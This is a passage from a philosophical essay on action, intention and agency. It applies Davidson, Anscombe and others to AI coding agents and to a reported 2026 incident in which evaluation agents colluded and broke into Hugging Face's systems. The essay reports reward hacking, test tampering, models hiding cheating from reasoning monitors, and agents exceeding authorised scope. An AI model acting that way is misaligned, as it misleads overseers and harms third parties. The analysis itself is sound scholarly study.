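Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, did something like this, though they weren't testing Davidson. Eighteen people rated charities, then saw the names of two at a time and pressed a left or right key as soon as they had decided. In some blocks of trials, they chose which charity should receive $1,000. In others, each charity would get $500 whichever key they pressed. The displays and movements were the same in both.

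The participants took about 2.3 seconds over a choice that mattered and 1 second over one that didn't. Their choices were also more consistent with their earlier ratings when the choice mattered, scoring 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.52 when it didn't.

A clear readiness potential came before the arbitrary presses but not before the deliberate ones. In the last second before an arbitrary press, 14 of the 18 people showed a significant downward trend in voltage, compared with 5 of 18 before a deliberate press. The evidence that there was no readiness potential at all before deliberate choices was inconclusive in the main analysis and moderate when the researchers measured the voltage from a different baseline, so it seems safest to say that the readiness potential was much weaker before these choices. The difference in speed doesn't seem to explain this, because the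 pattern was the same when the researchers compared people's faster deliberate choices with their slower arbitrary ones. A later signal, from the part of the brain that controls the hand, was about the same before both kinds of press.

Maoz and his colleagues suggest that two processes run side by side. One compares the values of the options and settles the choices that matter, and the other, a noisy process like the one Schurger describes, settles the arbitrary ones.

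This finding counts against extending Libet's conclusion to decisions like whom to marry or whether to poison Charles. But it doesn't show that a conscious choice starts a deliberate action. Comparing values is presumably also a brain process, and the study compared readiness potentials, not when people became aware of deciding. The finding fits Davidson's view quite well, since people's preferences strongly affected which key they pressed. But O'Connor could also accept it, because he thinks reasons make some decisions more likely than others.

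Libet and his colleagues thought that a flick of the wrist was a good test case because it had no larger meaning, so nothing outside the person seemed to control it. That lack of meaning also makes it a poor model of acting for a reason. *Action fluency and conscious intention* describes a proposal on which four features help to make an action volitional: the agent is conscious of it, it is spontaneous or innovative, it has no immediate external trigger, and it has a goal or responds to reasons. Most experiments examine only one of these. The students in Libet's experiment had a reason to move but none for preferring one moment to another, and the instruction not to plan discouraged them from looking for one. In 1977 Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this kind of selection "picking", as opposed to choosing. In such cases, it doesn't seem to matter much if noise determines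 the timing.

Such movements still matter, because they are probably part of most of what we do. Schurger's example is someone who reaches for a cup of coffee while reading the newspaper. She has a reason to drink the coffee, but no reason to reach for it now rather than half a second later. Noise would be more worrying if it also settled a choice like Ralph's between New York and Mayberry, but we can't tell from these experiments whether it does.

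### Feeling that one has acted

Wittgenstein's man with the electric current, who wrongly reports that he is moving his arm, has real counterparts. Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, studied seven patients awake during brain surgery. Stimulating the right inferior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, gave patients a strong intention and desire to move. Discover's *found a part of the brain that makes you want to move* quotes a 76-year-old who, asked whether he had moved, said, "No. I had a desire to roll my tongue in my mouth." After a stronger pulse, a 42-year-old exclaimed, "My hand, my hand moved", although the researchers detected no movement. Stimulating a premotor area further forward made patients move, but they denied having done so.

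Desmurget suggests that the stronger pulses reached areas that simulate how a movement should unfold. Normally, feedback from the body would then confirm that the movement had happened. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, notes that stimulating the supplementary motor cortex, which helps to plan movements, can produce an urge to move, as stimulating the parietal cortex can.

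National Geographic's *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* presents the study as a challenge to dualists like Descartes, who thought the mind exists outside the physical world. But Descartes believed that events in the body cause feelings in the mind, so he could have accepted that a current can cause a desire.

The study shows that people can feel they have moved when they haven't. This matters to agent causalists like O'Connor and Campbell, who count the experience of making a decision as evidence that we cause it. However, stimulating the brain can also make people see flashes that aren't there, and we don't conclude from this that eyesight is unreliable. The current also gave the man an urge to roll his tongue, but he didn't roll it, and he could feel the urge without deciding anything. The study therefore doesn't show whether a current could produce a decision that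 felt like the patient's own.

Another way to study the experience of acting is to ask people when an action and its effect seemed to happen. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, had nine people watch a clock like Libet's and press a key whenever they liked. In some blocks, a tone followed 250 milliseconds after the press. Compared with their judgements of a press or a tone on its own, people placed the press 15 milliseconds later and the tone 46 milliseconds earlier, so the interval seemed about 60 milliseconds shorter. When a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex made the hand twitch instead, again with a tone 250 milliseconds afterwards, people placed the twitch 27 milliseconds earlier and the tone 31 milliseconds later, so the interval seemed longer. The judgements hardly changed when the pulse made a click without moving the hand.

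In a second experiment, with 12 students, the effect depended on the delay. When the delay was the same throughout a block, people placed the tone 97 milliseconds earlier than they placed a tone on its own if the delay was 250 milliseconds, but only 11 milliseconds earlier if it was 650 milliseconds. The shift was also smaller when they couldn't predict the delay. Haggard and his colleagues called the effect "intentional binding" and suggested that the brain ties intentional actions to their effects. Many researchers have since used it to measure people's sense of agency without asking them about it directly.

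If binding tracks agency, people perceive time differently when they act than when a magnet moves their hands. This would be some evidence that the feeling of acting is usually reliable. But we still couldn't tell from it whether the person or her reasons caused the key press, because Davidson and the agent causalists agree that the key press is her action and the twitch isn't.

But binding may not be about agency. Ivanof (2021) found that the effect changes with the speed and size of the clock and with the instructions about when to act, which makes it hard to compare results across studies. A more basic doubt is that people may perceive any cause and its effect as closer together in time. In 2019 Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues used virtual reality to match the timing and position of what participants perceived with and without an intentional action, and found as much binding in both cases.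 This suggests that the shortened interval reflects a belief that one event caused the other, rather than a feeling of having done something. The tone followed the magnetic twitches just as regularly and yet seemed further away from them, which looks like a counterexample. But a hand that jumps by itself is surprising, and Haggard and his colleagues admit that the surprise could have made the two events seem further apart.

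## Whether artificial systems act and intend

Suppose a programmer asks a language model to make some software pass its tests. A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. This one works as an "agent", which in computing may mean only that a loop runs the model's output as commands and feeds back the results. It can read files, change them and run the tests. After several failed attempts, it opens the test file and changes an expected answer from 5 to 7. The tests now pass, but the software is still broken. Did the agent edit the tests intentionally?

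*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses tasks in which an agent has to write a function that passes the tests in a separate file, which it is told not to change. Some of the files require two different outputs for the same input, so an agent could not pass those tests honestly. The researchers took all 166 code-writing steps from 42 runs in which an agent cheated. They had another language model judge, looking at one edit at a time, whether the purpose of each was to pass the tests without a correct general solution. Anscombe would have thought this a poor way to find a purpose, since changing a 5 to a 7 looks the same whether someone is cheating or correcting a typo.

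As with the man at the pump, we can describe what happened in several ways. The agent sends a command, changes the test file, makes the tests pass and misleads the programmer. If this is an action at all, it might be intentional under the first three descriptions and not the fourth. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) gives a real example where the description matters. An agent working on Django, a framework for building websites, acknowledged a restriction on modifying tests, wrote that it would "just create a separate test file", and put one in the project's test folder. The paper classes this as tampering, though adding a file isn't obviously modifying one. If a person had done this, we would want to know whether she thought she was breaking the rule or keeping to it.

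### Two reasons for one edit

For Davidson, the agent edited the tests intentionally if states with the right content caused the edit in the right way. Those states could be a favourable attitude to making the tests pass and a belief that changing the 5 would do it. They could also be a favourable attitude to having correct tests and a belief that the 5 was a mistake. Where a test file contradicts itself, the agent would even be right to think that something in it was wrong. Each pair makes sense of the edit, so we have the problem of the poisoner's two motives again. If we ask the agent for its reason, we get more text, and we need to know whether the text correctly describes what produced the edit.

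Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested how far we can trust this reasoning. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models on questions where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

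A model can often answer quiz questions like these without writing much down, but sabotaging a test suite is harder to do without planning the steps. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned, while training on coding tasks, to make tests pass trivially, for example by ending the program before the tests could run. The model often wrote openly about this in its reasoning. A weaker model that read the reasoning caught 95 per cent of these tricks, compared with 60 per cent when it saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised the model for writing such thoughts. After enough of this training, it still cheated but no longer wrote about it.

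The written reasons are sometimes good evidence, but the same kind of trick can follow different text. If our agent writes "this expected value looks wrong", it may have been aiming for a correct test file, or it may have learned that edits go better after such remarks. The poisoner could be wrong about his motive too, but for Davidson one of the two possible motives was still the cause. The models in these two studies are well over a year old, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones.

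It is easier to look inside a model than inside a person. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues traced what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it produces an answer. When it added 36 and 59, one group of internal features computed the approximate sum while another computed the last digit. The model correctly answered 95, but when asked how it got there, it described carrying the one, as schoolchildren do, which was not the method it had used.

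Their study of rhyme is more encouraging for anyone looking for intentions. Given a line ending in "grab it", the model had features for "rabbit" active before it started the next line, which it then wrote to end in that word. When the researchers suppressed these features, the line ended in "habit" instead, and when they added features for "green", the model wrote a different line leading up to "green". Here a state that represents an outcome causes the steps towards it, and changing the outcome it represents changes the steps to match.

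This matters because a model could go wrong in the way Davidson's climber did. Suppose the agent writes "I mustn't touch test.py", and having that name in its recent text makes its next command more likely to go to test.py by mistake. A thought about editing the tests would have caused the edit, but the edit would be a slip, just as likely after "I must" as after "I mustn't". The repairs to Davidson's theory required a movement to vary with the content of the intention, and we can check whether a model's edits do. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini gave models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. On one set of tasks, GPT-5's rate of cheating fell from roughly 90 per cent to about 1 per cent under a stricter prompt with an instruction to stop and report such conflicts. This suggests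 that much of the cheating wasn't a slip of this kind, but it doesn't show which of the two reasons was operating when the model did cheat.

So a causal theorist could reasonably say that some systems have states that play part of the role of an intention. But no experiment of this kind has yet identified the attitude and the belief that produced a particular edit to a test file.

### Davidson on Turing's test

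In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which someone exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Davidson argued in "Turing's Test" (1990) that typed messages can't settle whether the machine means anything by its words. He thought we understand people because we can see how their words relate to the things around them, so the questioner would also have to see how the machine deals with the world.

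In other essays Davidson explained why other people matter too. When someone says "cow", her word has many causes, including the cow, the light reaching her eyes and events in her nerves. Her word is about cows because she and somebody else both respond to the same cow and to each other's responses. This also gives her the idea that she could be wrong. In 1987 Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and accidentally producing an exact double of him. The double would walk and talk like him, but he held that it would have no thoughts, because it had never learned its words by interacting with anything.

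This worry applies quite well to a language model that only exchanges messages, but less well to the agent in our example, because it opens and changes the same file as the programmer. If it says that line 40 expects a 5, she can check and tell it that it has the wrong line, and it can look again. This is at least something like two speakers and a shared object. The agent also has a history. It learned to use words through training on what people wrote, often followed by training on people's judgements of its answers. Even if someone copied it onto a new machine a minute ago, the copy resembles the original because it was made from it, whereas Davidson's double resembled him by coincidence.

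One could reply that training happened *to* the model, and that people's dealings with the world gave the text its meaning. This reply seems stronger for some words than for others. The agent deals directly with files and tests, but it has had much less to do with people who believe something false because of what it did. Davidson's doubt therefore seems most serious for the fourth description, that the agent misled the programmer.

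### Knowing without reading the record

Anscombe would ask whether the agent knows what it is doing without having to find out. An obvious reason to doubt that it does is that, when the programmer asks "Why did you change the test?", the model produces its answer from a text that includes every command it has sent. It could apparently answer just as well about someone else's commands if it had a record of them.

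When language models produce a new word, they draw on the internal states they computed for earlier words as well as on the words themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey tested whether these states affect a model's account of what it meant to say. He inserted a word the model would not have produced into its reply, such as "bread" in an exchange about a crooked painting, and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. He then repeated the test, but also inserted the internal pattern for "bread" at an earlier point, as if the model had already been thinking about bread. This time the model tended to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for it. The text was the same both times, so the model must have been using something besides the text.

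In another experiment in the same paper, Lindsey inserted patterns for various concepts and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, the best-performing model, noticed and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time with the best settings, and made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. On this evidence the ability is real, but it usually fails. The first experiment shows that an experimenter can also easily fool the model.

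Even a perfect version of this ability might not be what Anscombe meant by practical knowledge. If the model checks its earlier states to see whether it meant "bread", it is still finding out what it meant, by looking inward instead of at the page. Practical knowledge is supposed to be more like the shopper's list, where the mistake is in what the shopper buys if the purchases don't match the list. Coding agents can behave somewhat like the shopper. An agent may write that it will change line 40, see from the output that it has changed line 41, and correct the file without revising the plan. If it keeps doing this, the plan governs what happens to the file, and the agent doesn't need to look at the file to say what it is trying to do.

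But the plan the agent writes can differ from the plan it follows. Baker's model cheated without writing anything about cheating, so its written plan wasn't the one it followed when it changed the file. By Anscombe's standard, which tolerates only rare failures, our agent may well know that it is changing the test file. It is much less clear that it knows whether it is cheating.

### Whether anything is up to the agent

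van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, starts from Steward's description of agents as entities that things can be up to. For Steward it is enough if an animal settles how fast it eats. van Lier doesn't try to decide whether anything is truly up to anyone in this sense. She proposes that if things appear to be up to a system, it makes sense to call it an agent. She also borrows from Husserl the phrase "indeterminate determinability", for the way we can roughly expect what a person will do, given her character, without being able to say exactly.

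Language models seem to fit this description. They compute probabilities for the next word and usually pick among the likely ones at random, so an agent in the same situation might edit the tests in 30 runs out of 100. But the randomness typically comes from a formula that starts with a number called a seed, and fixing the seed and the rest of the set-up should produce the same run every time. We can therefore carry out something close to van Inwagen's thought experiment, in which God rewinds the universe. Fixing the seed leaves nothing open for the agent to settle. Changing it between runs allows the outcome to vary, but the seed comes from outside the agent's reasoning. Using a truly random source would satisfy the demand for indeterminism, but it wouldn't make the edit any more the agent's doing.

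This apparent problem for artificial agents is the objection from luck, which Steward also has to answer for birds. If she can say that a bird settles where to turn its head even though chance events in its brain helped determine the outcome, we would need a reason why a machine couldn't do the same. According to van Lier, Steward is sceptical about artificial agents but doesn't rule them out. A determinist who thinks the bird settles where to turn its head because the decisive causes operate in the bird can say the same about a computer without further argument.

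van Lier also asks whether a language model can choose not to respond, and whether it can settle anything without a prompt. Our agent did have an alternative to editing the tests, since it could have stopped and reported that it couldn't make them pass. On the evidence from *ImpossibleBench*, models do sometimes take that option. Its goal, however, came from the programmer. van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, consider this more important than randomness. For them, what an agent does depends on its own history, on its repertoire of possible behaviour and on its surroundings, and all three change as it acts. It also develops new goals while pursuing those it started with, like a capuchin monkey that learns to crack nuts with a stone and then tries the stone on everything else. They concluded that the language models of the time weren't agents yet,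 though they thought that simulated characters with memories and plans, which another group had put in a small virtual town, might count as agents inside that town.

Part of that verdict is out of date. In their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025, updated July 2026) report that most modern AI agents already have components for memory, planning, using tools and adapting as they go. An agent that starts out fixing software and ends up trying to defeat its tests has arguably formed a new goal of its own, though only as a means to the goal it was given. Chai and Railton say that people still specify the final goals of most of these systems, which are free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans.

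### Dreyfus and the missing body

Hubert Dreyfus used Merleau-Ponty's ideas to argue against artificial intelligence in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Researchers at the time were trying to make computers intelligent by giving them facts and rules. Dreyfus objected that any situation contains endlessly many facts, and that a rule for picking out the relevant ones would need another rule for when to apply it. He argued that people don't have this problem because they have bodies, with skills and needs, so things already matter to them in some ways and not others. A chair looks like something to sit on because we get tired and our knees bend. On this view, the "I can" makes intelligent action possible and isn't just a feeling that accompanies it.

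The test-editing case closely resembles Dreyfus's examples. An experienced programmer who hears "make the tests pass" doesn't consider changing the tests, because she sees without being given a rule that they stand for working software. The agent took the words literally. But this explanation doesn't cover an agent that has just acknowledged a rule against changing the tests. Most of Dreyfus's argument was also about programs that followed explicit rules, whereas language models learn from examples and aren't given a list of what is relevant. He took learning networks more seriously, though he doubted that they would generalise as we do without bodies and needs like ours.

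One reply is to give the machine a body. Chai and Railton call an agent "embodied" if it acts on its surroundings through something like a body, and they note that a household robot that restocks the fridge needs more complicated planning than a chatbot. The robot has to reach past the milk without knocking it over, read the dates on packets and adjust its movements as it goes. They describe such robots as still mostly in research and early deployment. This partly supports Dreyfus, because ordinary kitchen skills have turned out to be harder to build into a machine than the ability to write software.

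Another reply is that a body needn't be made of flesh or metal. Our agent can send a range of commands, and it meets resistance when the computer denies it permission to change a file. It can then try another way, much as Husserl's pianist slows down and presses harder. So it has something like a repertoire, and it can be wrong about what it is able to do. But it seems to have nothing at stake. The pianist minds if her hand is stiff, and a hungry animal has to find food. If the tests fail, that isn't bad for the agent in any obvious way. Someone could argue that caring about an outcome just is working hard and flexibly towards it, but a phenomenologist would say that this leaves out what made the pianist's "I can" hers. I suspect both are right about different things. The agent may be able to act on files without having a lived sense of being able to, in which case Dreyfus was describing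 the human way of being an agent and not the only one.

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett thought we could avoid many of these questions. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. We can work it out from physics, from what the thing was designed to do, or by treating it as a rational agent and asking what it ought to do given its beliefs and desires. With a chess computer, only the third is practical. We expect it to protect its queen because it "wants" to win and "believes" that the queen is in danger. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way really has beliefs and desires, since there is nothing more to having them.

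On this view, our agent wanted the tests to pass if attributing that desire to it helps us predict its behavior. If someone locked the test file, we would expect the agent to look for another way to make the tests pass, and agents do sometimes behave like this. We can also use the stance to compare motives. If the agent wanted the tests to be correct, we would expect it to leave alone a test that is clearly right but hard to pass.

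A standard objection is that the stance attributes agency too easily, since it lets us say that a thermostat wants the room to be warm. Dennett accepted this and added that there is far less to predict about a thermostat, so we lose little if we describe it mechanically. A more troublesome objection comes from Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting because of it. Two motives may lead to the same predictions in every situation we can think of testing, and Dennett would then have to say that there is no fact about which one the agent acted on. This is hard to believe about the poisoner, and it is easier to believe about a language model only if we already doubt that the model has motives.

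### Two formal definitions

Computer scientists have tried to define precisely what it is for behaviour to depend on reasons. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, but the ground is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability only 0.75. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If we moved the cheese so that it was usually on the left, let the mouse find out, and the mouse started choosing left, it would be an agent. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't one, because it wouldn't be a different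 size if the pipe were wider.

A thermostat fails this test too. If we rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would behave as before. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same about most systems that learn by trial and error, because these stop adapting once training ends. On this view, the agent is the training process and not the trained system.

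Suppose the programmer checks the work with a separate copy of the tests, so that editing the file achieves nothing. If we tell the model this and it stops editing, it has adapted without new training, because a language model can take account of what it reads. In that respect it passes the test for agency by itself. If it goes on editing, the edit is more like a habit left over from training in which edits worked, and only the training process would adapt. So the same model can be an agent with respect to some changes and not others. This result seems sensible, but it is awkward if the training process turns out to be the agent, since nobody would say that the training process edited the file.

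Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Informally, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, if Alice waters her plants but would not want to if they were going to grow anyway, she intends to make them grow.

Suppose that passing the tests is worth 10 to our agent and disobeying an instruction costs it 2. Editing the tests is then worth 8 and leaving them alone is worth 0. We can go through the outcomes in turn:

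- If the tests were sure to pass anyway, leaving them alone would be worth 10. So the agent intended to make them pass.
- If someone else were sure to change the 5 to a 7, the tests would pass and leaving them alone would again be worth 10. So it intended the change to the file, as a means.
- If the programmer were sure to be misled anyway but the tests still failed, leaving them alone would be worth 0. So it didn't intend to mislead her, even if it knew that it would.

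The last answer changes if the agent values the programmer's approval, which it gets only if she thinks the software works. Misleading her is then also a means, so the agent intended it. The definition therefore distinguishes between two agents that make the same edit. Experiments could tell them apart, for example by telling the agent that the programmer already knows the software is broken.

Ward and colleagues refine the definition to allow for agents with several reasons, none of them enough by itself. They look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative just as good. They also make intention depend on the particular circumstances. If one of the tests passes or fails at random and would have passed this time anyway, the agent didn't intentionally make it pass.

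The definition doesn't solve Davidson's problem about the poisoner. Suppose the agent values both passing the test and having a correct test file, and either would be enough to make it edit the file. We would have to guarantee both outcomes to make leaving the file alone as good as editing it, so by this definition the agent intended both. But like the poisoner, it may have acted for only one of them. The definition is based on the assumption that everything the agent values helps to produce its choice.

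It also takes for granted that there was a choice. Ward and colleagues say that the nephew who runs over his uncle by accident didn't intend to, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. That answer doesn't help with the climber, who knew whom he was holding. If we model his loosening grip as a decision, it follows that he meant to drop the man. To avoid this, we have to know already that it wasn't a decision, which is what we wanted to learn from a theory of action.

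### What has followed

More recent work has mostly applied or questioned these ideas. One later proposal measures how goal-directed a system is by how well we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is maximising something. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that even if we agree on what counts as cheese and have a working idea of intention, we still haven't said what counts as *wanting* cheese. We would likewise have to say what counts as wanting the tests to pass.

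*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers systems that learn which actions are rewarded without representing the outcomes of those actions. It uses a definition of intent from the legal philosopher Antony Duff: the agent wants an outcome, believes that an action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. This definition does not require planning. If training rewards an outcome and makes the actions that lead to it more frequent, perhaps we can say that the agent wants the outcome and believes those actions might bring it about. The paper acknowledges that this may stretch "belief" too far, and it seems to. If an agent edited tests only because such edits had been rewarded in training, its history would explain the edits, but it is not obvious that the agent would have a reason for making them.

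*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) calls Ward and colleagues' definition "behavioral rather than mentalistic" and uses it to exclude accidental misleading from deception. It then assesses intent by asking why an algorithm has the structure it has. But the reason for a design belongs to the designer, so this assesses the designer's intent instead of the system's. Even if nobody designed our agent to edit tests, we would still want to know whether it did so intentionally. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which surveys formal theories of intention and mostly follows Bratman's idea of intentions as lasting plans, says that it doesn't model beliefs or states of mind. It also reports that a well-known textbook on multi-agent systems calls trying to define intention formally "the road to hell".

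### Degrees or a threshold

Whether an artificial system is an agent may not be a yes-or-no question. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes agency along five dimensions: pursuing goals, working without intervention, affecting the world directly, planning ahead, and acting for reasons. One system can score higher than another on some dimensions and lower on others, so it may make no sense to ask which is more of an agent. Chai and Railton similarly give each system a profile, based on seven capacities that include representing its surroundings, forming expectations and learning from mistakes. They see little reason to deny that a robot vacuum cleaner or a sponge larva is an agent, as long as we remember how limited its profile is.

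Our agent would have an uneven profile. It plans well, needs little help once it has started, and changes things itself, unlike a chatbot that only produces text for people to act on. But it waits for a prompt and doesn't choose its final goals.

Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, argue that insisting on a threshold for agency gets in the way of practical questions. A car's anti-lock brakes make adjustments too fast for any driver to control. They think that if we call only the driver an agent, we will find it hard to describe what the car contributed to an accident. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil reply that we treat agents differently from things that only resemble them. Someone who learns that her cat likes pushing mugs off tables, for example, stops leaving mugs there. They say that we rely on machines but don't trust them, and that we would want to know whether they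 were agents before we started trusting them.

Khazaei (2026), in *The Challenge of Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, seeks a middle position by calling AI systems "quasi-agents", which behave in stable, complicated and agent-like ways but aren't subjects and lack intentionality of their own. She draws partly on the seventeenth-century Persian philosopher Mullā Ṣadrā, for whom agency is a way of existing rather than a pattern of behaviour. The label is useful to someone who already accepts that these systems lack intentionality, but it gives us no way to find out whether that is true.

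The graded accounts probably describe better how these systems differ, but they don't remove the threshold, because our question was about one edit and not the agent's whole profile. Dung's fifth dimension also has a condition. He suggests that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, and endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether there are less demanding ways to act for reasons. If there aren't, most animals don't act for reasons, and our agent does only if what it writes about its reasons is connected with what leads it to act. The experiments on written reasoning and introspection discussed earlier bear on whether that connection exists.

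None of this settles whether such systems are conscious. Dung assumes that a system could act intentionally without having experiences, though he acknowledges that this is controversial. Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think that AI agents have experiences, but they still count them as agents. Davidson's conditions and the formal definitions don't mention experience. The "I can", however, describes how a body seems to the person whose body it is. If the agent that edited the tests has no experiences, it has no "I can" in that sense, but it could still have edited them for a reason.

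## Who answers for what an artificial agent does

Suppose the software whose tests the agent edited controls drug pumps in a hospital, and a pump gives a patient 7 milligrams of a drug instead of 5. The programmer, the hospital and the company that trained the model never wanted this to happen. Whether the agent caused the overdose, or even intended it, can be a separate question from who should be held to account, as it is for the sleeping lifeguard and the small child who bites his sister. So even if we knew that the agent edited the tests intentionally, we wouldn't yet know who should answer to the patient.

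### The responsibility gap

In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that when machines learn, sometimes nobody can answer for what they do. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can foresee and control its behaviour well enough.
2. A machine that learns follows rules that it picked up from experience and that nobody wrote.
3. So it may do harm that its maker and its user could neither foresee nor prevent.
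4. The machine isn't the sort of thing we can hold responsible.
5. So nobody is responsible for some harms, even though we would have blamed a person who did the same thing.

Matthias called this a "responsibility gap". The usual reply is that people choose to build, sell and use these machines, often for profit, knowing they can't fully predict what the machines will do. Someone who keeps a tiger in her garden can't predict which neighbour it will attack or when, but that uncertainty is a reason to build a better fence. On this view, step 1 requires her to foresee only the kind of harm.

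*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* makes a similar reply about American negligence law. It argues that developers put responsibility in the wrong place if they claim that a harm was unforeseeable because the particular route to it was novel, complex or obscure. A strange route, like the one through the stampeding pigs, may matter to whether a killing was intentional, but it matters much less to whether somebody was careless.

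This reply seems right about most cases, but it doesn't close the gap completely. If the hospital ran every test a reasonable hospital would run, it may still be fair to make it compensate the patient, even though its managers would have nothing to feel guilty about and nobody else would be to blame.

In practice, people seem ready to blame somebody, usually a human, though not necessarily the right one. In a 2020 study, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a person and an automated system killed a pedestrian. When only one of the two made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human driver.

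### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Each agent was supposed to work alone and break into a piece of software by exploiting one particular weakness. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, and spent six days at OpenAI.

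The agents' written reasoning suggested two main motives. One was to find solutions to their tasks, or records of how other agents had tried to solve them. The other was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records, so at least 86 expressed both. This raises the problem of Davidson's poisoner again. Wijk and colleagues report that the scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent of these agents, and solutions or records for about 30 per cent, but they admit that the two were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), by contrast, calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident.

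OpenAI's account gives some reason to put the scorer first. Most of the agents already had the correct answer, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained it in the intended way. Someone who already has the answer has less reason to steal it, although a stolen solution might have shown an approved way of reaching it. The scorer made no such check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

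The evidence for these motives consists of about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, far too much for three people to read. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They had no time to check its classification of motives carefully. Even a perfect classification would have shown only what the agents wrote, which isn't always what led them to act.

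There is better evidence that the agents knew they were going beyond their task. In the transcripts, one agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server and not Hugging Face. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded that the attack was part of its task. This evidence is hard to reconcile with Fortune's (2026) claim in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", though the Hugging Face employee it quoted may have been right that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

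Nobody asked the agents to answer for what they had done. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model mainly responsible, so the investigators couldn't question it and talked to nine OpenAI researchers instead. The company answered in public that no human had directed the dangerous actions, and in its technical report it called them an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests.

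There were warning signs before the attack, so it is a weaker example of Matthias's gap than an attack nobody could have foreseen. An internal team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, as well as some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to one of these hacking tests and advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. We can therefore ask whether people were careful enough without first deciding what the agents intended.

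### Exempt, or outside the practice?

Could Hugging Face's staff reasonably resent the agents themselves? None of Strawson's ordinary excuses seems to apply. The agents knew what they were doing, nobody forced them, and they could have stopped, as at least one did. If a student broke into an office to find out how the examiners would mark her paper, the office's owners would resent her indifference to them even if she meant them no harm. So if resenting the agents makes no sense, it must be because of what they are.

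A small child is exempt from blame, but he is being brought into the practice of holding people responsible. His parents ask how he would like it if his sister bit him, partly because such talk helps him become someone who can answer for what he does. A bear that steals food from campers is outside the practice altogether. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) uses this example to show that a creature can be conscious and act with a purpose without deserving blame. Reasoning with the bear is pointless, so the campers should lock up their food.

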